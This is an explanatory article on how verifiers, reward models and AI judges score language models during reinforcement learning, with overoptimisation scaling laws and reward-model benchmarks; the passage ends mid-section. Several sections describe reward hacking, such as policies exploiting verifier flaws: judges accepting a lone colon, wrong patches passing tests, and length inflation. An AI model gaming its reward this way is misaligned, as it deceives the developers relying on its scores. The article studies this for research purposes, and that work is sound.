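# How reward models, verifiers and AI judges scale in the reinforcement learning of language models

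## What supplies the reward when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, after those models have learned to predict text from a large body of documents. The score is the reward. Anything that supplies it is a verifier, whether a short program that compares a final answer with an answer key or a second language model that grades the answer. The model being trained is the policy, and a rollout is one complete answer sampled from it.

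Rewards alone can greatly improve a model's performance. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model on maths, coding and logic problems with no worked solutions to imitate. Two rules supplied the reward, one for a correct final answer and one for following a set format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

However, many of the tasks people want language models to do have no answer key. Scoring a legal memo or a short story requires a verifier that can interpret text, and such a verifier can make mistakes. Training on these tasks therefore depends on how good the verifiers are and whether they improve as fast as the policies they score.

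### One training step

In a well-known puzzle, a hundred passengers board a plane with a hundred seats. The first has lost their boarding pass and sits in a random seat. Each later passenger takes their assigned seat if it is free and a random free seat otherwise. The task is to find the probability that the last passenger gets their assigned seat, and the answer is 1/2.

The training system samples a group of rollouts from the policy, say eight. Sampling is random, so the eight differ. Suppose that two reach the right answer and six go wrong, and that the verifier gives the two a reward of 1 and the six a reward of 0. The most common recipe today is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$ by comparing it with the rest of the group:

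$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for the tokens in the other six, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update. Then the system samples new rollouts on new problems and repeats the step. DeepSeek-R1's developers used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step.

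An older algorithm, PPO, does the same job with a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with the group average, which saves memory and computation. But a verifier is useful to GRPO only to the extent that it gives different scores to answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all eight rollouts receive the same score, every advantage is zero, and the group adds nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong.

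Many recipes also hold the policy near its starting point. They measure the distance between the policy $\pi$ and the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer sampled from the policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At zero the two models behave identically; at one nat, the policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The training objective subtracts this distance, multiplied by a coefficient, from the reward term. DeepSeekMath's coefficient was 0.04. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.001, and its developers also moved the reference point forward to the latest policy every 400 steps. Others leave the penalty out: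 *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) does so for simplicity and to save memory, and the recipe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no KL term either. With a weak penalty or none, less stands between the policy and whatever flaws the verifier has.

A verifier can also improve answers without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Like reinforcement learning, this shifts the distribution of answers, and the standard formula for the size of the shift is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same scale. The shift is about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

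### From exact checkers to AI judges

Verifiers that cover more tasks tend to be less trustworthy.

Exact checkers are programs that test the policy's output. In mathematics, the policy writes its final answer in a marked place and the checker compares it with the key. For code, the checker runs the program against unit tests, and for formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean confirms each step. These checks take little compute, and DeepSeek's engineers preferred them wherever they applied because they resist manipulation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Later audits found that they can still make errors and be exploited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier error, cites one in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference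 answer. In another, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Even Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. All of these checkers also need a key, a test suite or a formal statement for every task.

Scalar reward models need none of those. A developer collects comparison labels, each a record that a person, or a model standing in for one, preferred one of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and an answer. The usual way to fit it, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in detail, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences:

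$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, averaged over the labels. Only differences count, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. That suits GRPO, which also looks only at differences within a group.

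The labels can also come from a model instead of people. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, an earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The developers kept only the 66,000 pairs whose average scores clearly differed. A reward model trained this way can score any text, but it has learned which answers tend to win comparisons, and those aren't always good answers.

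A scalar reward model normally gives an outcome reward, one score for the finished answer. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning instead, commonly as correct, neutral or incorrect. In the plane puzzle, such a model could mark down a rollout that reaches 1/2 by a false argument, even though its final answer matches the answer key. Training a process reward model requires a person or an automated method to label the steps.

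Generative verifiers write their verdict as text, usually after some reasoning. Many compare an answer with a reference, as an exact checker does, but can also match equivalent answers written differently, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". An AI judge is a language model that grades answers more broadly, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include recommending emergency care and not naming a diagnosis. In the small-judges experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model gave a separate yes or no on each criterion, and the system combined the verdicts by weight into one reward. With a suitable rubric, this method can grade nearly any task that people can describe, but the judge can misread the answer and the rubric can omit important criteria.

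The ordering by trust is rough. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that verifiers that gave a direct judgment resisted nonsense inputs better than those that reasoned first.

DeepSeek's handling of this trade-off changed between 2025 and 2026. For DeepSeek-R1, in early 2025, it chose not to use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked the same problem. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but for other tasks it had replaced scalar reward models with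 rubrics and a generative verifier, with the policy itself doing the grading.

### What training does to a verifier's errors

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Suppose that one of the two correct rollouts in the plane puzzle ends in "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and that the checker compares the strings literally. Only the other correct rollout then earns a reward. Its advantage rises to +2.65, while the advantage of the rollout ending in "0.5" drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so the update makes a correct solution less likely.

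Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three popular ones on maths datasets and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but that they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Model-based verifiers more often err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

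Such percentages measure static accuracy, how often a verifier is right on a fixed set of answers. During training, however, the policy's answers change in response to the scores. A flaw that the policy triggers by chance once in 100,000 rollouts would probably not appear in a test set of 8,000 answers. But the DeepSeek-R1 run that used only rule-based rewards lasted 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, over five million in all, and would trigger such a flaw about fifty times even if the policy never changed. GRPO then amplifies it. When one rollout in a group of 16 earns a reward and the other 15 fail, the lone success has an advantage of +3.87, against +1 for each success when half the group succeeds. A trick that works on problems the policy cannot solve thus gets the largest advantage that the formula allows, and each update makes the trick more likely to recur.

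Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which no feature of the answer predicts, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, and only if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, some AI judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. This flaw does not affect error rates measured on a test set of sincere attempts, but it causes many errors once a policy has found it. Nearly all published error rates come from fixed test sets, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how far these rates understate the exploitable errors that appear during reinforcement learning.

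To detect the problem, researchers compare the proxy reward, which the policy trains on, with a gold reference, a more trusted score that is kept out of training and used only to check whether gains in the proxy are real. If the proxy keeps rising while the gold reference falls, the policy is overoptimising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The ideal gold reference would be careful human judgment, but that is expensive, so most experiments use a substitute. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of three frontier models from different companies. The paper describes this panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth. The members' agreement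 with human graders supports that caution, at about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that balances both directions of error. A gap between proxy and gold is good evidence that a policy has exploited its verifier, but the lack of a gap is weaker evidence that it hasn't, since both scores may miss the same errors.

### Scaling the verifier

Developers can scale up a verifier by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training it on more labelled data, or letting it use more computation for each final verdict, either by reasoning longer or by combining several verdicts. An exact checker gains little from any of these, so questions of scale mainly concern verifiers that are themselves models.

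Verifiers may not keep up with policies as they improve. The DeepSeekMath team, which introduced GRPO, observed that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy as training goes on, and experimented with retraining it on the policy's newer outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier working without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with rule-based checkers, which wrongly reject more answers from stronger models.

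Checking answers also adds to the time and compute that training takes. Huang and colleagues added a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters that read only the answers their rules had rejected, and training took 25.7% longer. Rubrics add more work because each answer is judged on several criteria. The prompts in the reinforcement learning experiment of *Autorubric* (2026) had 7.4 criteria each on average, and judging cost about 12 dollars for 50 steps of a small run. At 512 rollouts per step, the same rubrics would require some 3,800 verdicts per step if the judge marked each criterion separately. If the judge is the same size as the policy, generating those verdicts takes more compute than generating the answers once the average verdict is longer than about a seventh of an answer.

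## How far can a policy be optimised against a reward model of a given size?

Overoptimisation usually begins only after a period of real improvement. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured when it begins and how far a larger reward model postpones it, using a separate reward model in place of human graders. Later work on the question still starts from their curves.

### The experiment

The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers sampled pairs of answers from a policy, scored them with the gold model and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement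 learning with PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the top one was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Of 100 answers, the top one was a muddled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Of 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored well on both. The gold score is this erratic on single prompts, but its average over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly as the number of answers grows.

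### Two laws for the gold score

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues call that square root $d$. They found that the gain in gold score, $R$, fits one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

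A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise more steeply, and a larger $\beta$ makes it stop rising sooner. Both values differ between the two methods and also depend on the proxy and its training data.

The researchers found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the gold score for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

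The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reward model has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Its peak is at $d = 2$, where the gold gain is 0.8. A better reward model with the same $\alpha$ and half the $\beta$ peaks at $d = 4$, with a gain of 1.6. To see how many answers this takes, square $d$ to get the KL and solve the best-of-n formula, $\text{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, for $n$:

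| Answers drawn per prompt | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain, β = 0.2 | Gold gain, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.60 |

Halving $\beta$ doubles the best attainable gain, but reaching that maximum would take 24 million answers, which is impractical. The two reward models perform almost equally well with ten answers, but with 60,000 the better one gives almost three times the gain. A better reward model therefore helps most when a developer optimises hard.

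The conversion from KL to $n$ is less exact than most papers assume. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n. The bound is close to the actual KL when every possible answer is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the $n$ samples, which is realistic for long, free-form answers. But if a policy had only two equally likely answers, the KL of best-of-n could never exceed 0.69 nats, while the bound would keep growing with $n$.

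In the reinforcement learning law, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of $d$, so the decline is gentler. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so it is very sensitive to $\beta$. With a hypothetical $\alpha$ of 0.6, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and doubles the gain at the peak from 1.5 to 3.0.

A nat of KL also corresponds to different amounts of improvement under the two methods. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL as best-of-n in these experiments. Best-of-n picks among answers that the starting policy already gives. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step, and some of the accumulated change may have no effect on the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL,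 the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak. They said in an online discussion of the paper that they had measured KL mostly because earlier work did.

### What moves the peak

With the policy and the data held constant, $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. In best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering $\beta$.

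Some of what raises a proxy score is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly, and Gao and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting this loss. Under fairly mild assumptions, noise alone would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. The reversal requires errors that grow as the policy's answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after length had stopped helping. On this interpretation, $\beta$ measures the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers, which are smaller for larger proxies. In reply to a reader's doubts, Gao and colleagues agreed that the two effects are not clearly separate outside the simplest case of noise.

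These trends do not give a safe KL limit for, say, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, because the coefficients were fitted to one family of models, one set of prompts and one scale of scores. A developer with a different set-up would have to fit them again. All the models were also small by present standards, but the benefit of a larger reward model has since appeared at a larger scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes. The policy did best on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, when trained against the largest, which had 72 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

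**Preference data.** More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. A proxy that guesses at random has a test loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. The researchers suspected that two proxies with equal test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, even if they differed in size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

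**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from better answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are little evidence for a general rule, and in a more recent study larger policies peaked sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing against a judge that reasons before its verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and their 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the measurements ended at about step 460. The two findings may be compatible, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps where Gao and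 colleagues measured KL, and a larger policy could reach the same KL in fewer steps.

**The KL penalty.** Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to the reward did not change the gold score at any given KL, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and found something similar. A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation by itself reduced performance considerably.

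Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human labellers disagree with one another about that often. Larger proxies and more data again gave higher gold scores. Scores also rose when they trained five copies of the same proxy with different random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores, which was cheaper than using a larger proxy or more data. An answer that only some of the copies overrated then no longer earned a high reward. In best-of-n this removed overoptimisation, up to the 12,500 answers per prompt that their compute allowed. In reinforcement learning it did so when combined with a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong as a single proxy needed. These gains added to those from a larger proxy.

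**Fresh labels.** The reinforcement learning law also gives an estimate of what it is worth to retrain the reward model during training. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new proxy on the current policy's answers before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

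The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows with the distance covered and with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

### Methods with no separate reward model

Direct preference methods can overoptimise even though they don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparison data, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on a summarisation task, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their gold reference was the share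 of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-written ones in the dataset. With all three methods, this share rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the KL constraint was loose, the share often peaked after the policy had trained on only a quarter of the data.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these results well, but a parabola in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the results are not evidence for the logarithmic form. The smallest policy overoptimised earliest and most severely. Policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiments, but in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model.

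Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that the comparison data don't constrain. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one label that prefers the first to the second and one that prefers the second to the first. DPO's training loss is lowest when the policy treats those two answers alike. The policy can do this by splitting all the probability between them, or by giving all of it to the third answer, about which there are no data. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so they leave far more of the policy unconstrained. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the rise and fall is remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

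### What more preference data can buy

Gao and colleagues found a tidy relation between their coefficients and the size of the proxy, but none for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

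Their theory starts from a simplified world with a very large stock of possible answers. The gold reward of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the stock relevant. Before the prompt is known, annotators compare $M$ pairs of answers, picked without regard to their rewards. A policy may then use the labels to move up to $K$ nats away from a starting policy that chooses blindly. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain cannot exceed

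$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

One half of the proof concerns the KL budget and would hold even if the labels gave every reward exactly. The starting policy chooses its answer independently of the rewards, so the reward it gets is a draw from the bell curve. A policy that moves $K$ nats away can make outcomes that had probability about $e^{-K}$ typical, but it can't reliably reach anything much rarer. On a bell curve, a draw that rare lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above the mean. Formally, a standard inequality about KL shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimising this over $t$ gives exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

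The other half concerns the data and would hold even with an unlimited KL budget. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. At most about $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even if all their rewards were known, a policy could do no better than choose the best of them, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is on average at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean. The gain can't exceed the lower of the two limits.

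Aouad and colleagues also show that if annotators compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, the attainable gain is within a constant factor of the bound, even when the labels are noisy.

The law suggests a KL budget of about $\log M$, less an allowance for comparisons irrelevant to the prompt. For 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 12.6 nats. In the theory, exceeding the budget need not do harm, because the gold score would level off and stay level if the proxy score were always the best estimate that the labels allow. On this account, the gold score falls in the earlier curves because the proxies overrate answers they have little data on.

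To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak with noiseless labels, and 95% to 96% when noise flipped about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to $M$ or to $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, explaining 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

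The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (99.0% against 99.2%), and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The theory also assumes that the labels are uninformative about any answer outside the comparisons, whereas every test answer in the experiment was new. Any gains from the proxies therefore came from generalising, which the theory represents only through the fraction $p$. Finally, Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They selected among answers from a fixed policy, or reweighted those answers to imitate reinforcement learning.

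If the fitted line continues, increasing the number of labels tenfold, from 300,000 to 3 million, would add only about 30% of what the proxy gained between 600 and 300,000 labels. Under plain $\log M$ the figure would be 37%, so the choice of formula makes little difference to a developer's budget. These estimates are for labels on new prompts, because the experiment grew the dataset from 2 prompts to 1,000 while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. Labels on the policy's own improved answers, as in the retraining scheme above, might do better. The proof does not cover them, because it requires pairs to be chosen without using information about the rewards from earlier labels.

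## Do larger reward models judge more accurately?

Larger reward models usually judge more accurately when the training data is held constant. But better labels or a better starting model can add as much accuracy as a tenfold increase in parameters, and size adds little on questions of taste. Most of the evidence concerns static accuracy, which is much easier to measure than the effect of optimising a policy against the reward model but predicts that effect only weakly.

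### How a benchmark scores a reward model

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead. Another makes the same mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, its near-copy 4.47 and the longer wrong answer 4.66. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so the comparison with the near-copy counts as a success, even though a gap of 0.01 means a preference probability barely above 50% under the Bradley-Terry model.

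The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. For most of them, the same model wrote the right and wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three, both answers have the same style (normal). In another three, the right answer has the more elaborate style (easy), and in the last three, the wrong answer does (hard). Guessing scores 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that the official scoring code weights the four subjects equally, so the 129 chat prompts together count as much as the 529 maths prompts.

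*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes guesses less likely to succeed. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so a guess is right 25% of the time. A model that scored the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 73% of these prompts right. One subset, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right answers.

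When RM-Bench appeared, the best reward model had 8 billion parameters and scored 70.1%, while one with 340 billion scored 69.5%. The smaller model got only 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to prefer the more elaborate answer. The two models also differed in training data and design, so measuring the effect of size requires a more controlled comparison.

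### Size with the data held constant

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained seven scalar reward models on the same 26 million comparisons, starting from Qwen3 and Llama language models. The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage. The human preference test uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Human preference |
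|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 70.9 | 90.3 | 54.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 75.2 | 93.0 | 59.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 77.8 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 79.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 72.3 | 91.3 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 77.1 | 91.5 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 85.8 | 97.0 | 86.5 | 77.3 |

Accuracy rises with size in both families. Among the Qwen3 models, the gain on RM-Bench comes mostly from the hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer looks more impressive than the correct one. Accuracy on the easy comparisons barely changes.

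The starting model also matters a lot. The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 6.5 points, more than Qwen3 gained between 1.7 and 8 billion. In their own training runs, Malik and colleagues also found that larger reward models generally did better, but on maths those built on a 7-billion Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion Llama models, probably because Qwen is strong at maths. Of the Llama-based reward models they released, the 70-billion one scored 76.1% on RewardBench 2 and the 8-billion one 72.8%. The larger model was 8 points better at maths and 12 points better on Ties, but slightly worse at checking whether an answer followed precise instructions.

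For code, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, compared three sizes of scalar reward model on static accuracy and on performance in use. To make the training data, they ran programs that a policy had written during reinforcement learning against tests, and counted a program that passed every test as better than one that failed any. The trained reward models score new programs without running them. In the table, the best-of-8 column gives the percentage of problems solved, and the last column gives the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter policy after training against each reward model.

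| Reward model parameters (billions) | RM-Bench | Best-of-8 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 78.8 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

All three measures improve with size, although another table in the paper puts the 8-billion-parameter model's best-of-8 result at 42.9. The policy started at 25.0% and reached 37.0% when the tests supplied the reward, so a 4-billion-parameter reward model was enough to match the tests. The reward models learned only from code, but the 8-billion-parameter one also beat a general-purpose reward model of the same size on RM-Bench's chat and maths questions.

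### Better labels

The largest improvement in the Skywork results came from data. The team's previous and new reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.1% and 85.8% on the seven benchmarks. This 16.7-point gain is twice what the Qwen3 models gained from a thirteenfold increase in size. Even the new 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged higher than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8%.

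The new data differed in quantity and quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues began with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. Human annotators checked a small part of them using search engines, code execution and language models. The team trained a reward model, found the checked comparisons it got wrong, and looked for similar ones in the unchecked pool. Language models then relabelled those, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. In a second stage without human labour, the team kept the comparisons whose labels matched the reward model's predictions and had language models judge the rest again.

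Adding more data without this checking helped little. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on a reward model trained on the small starting set. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked comparisons, 1.8% of that version, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

The quality of the checking mattered too. In a smaller experiment with a starting score of 71.0, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. Checking by human annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had written guidance for each comparison, and 3.2 when they could use the full set of tools.

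Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of label quality. They trained one reward model on programs checked against verified contest tests and another on programs checked against automatically generated tests, which miss more bugs. They then used each to train a policy on a third set of problems. The policy trained with the first reward model scored 0.7, 2.6 and 4.4 points higher on three coding benchmarks. For comparison, increasing the reward model from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had raised the policy's average score by 3.2 points.

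### Which kinds of judgement improve with scale

The largest scaling experiment on preference data is *WorldPM* (2025), in which Wang, Lin and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Their 15 million comparisons came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more net votes counted as the better one. During training they tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, which fell into three groups:

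- **Adversarial tests** pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error or misses the point. The loss fell as a power law at every model size, meaning that each tenfold increase in data cut it by about the same percentage.
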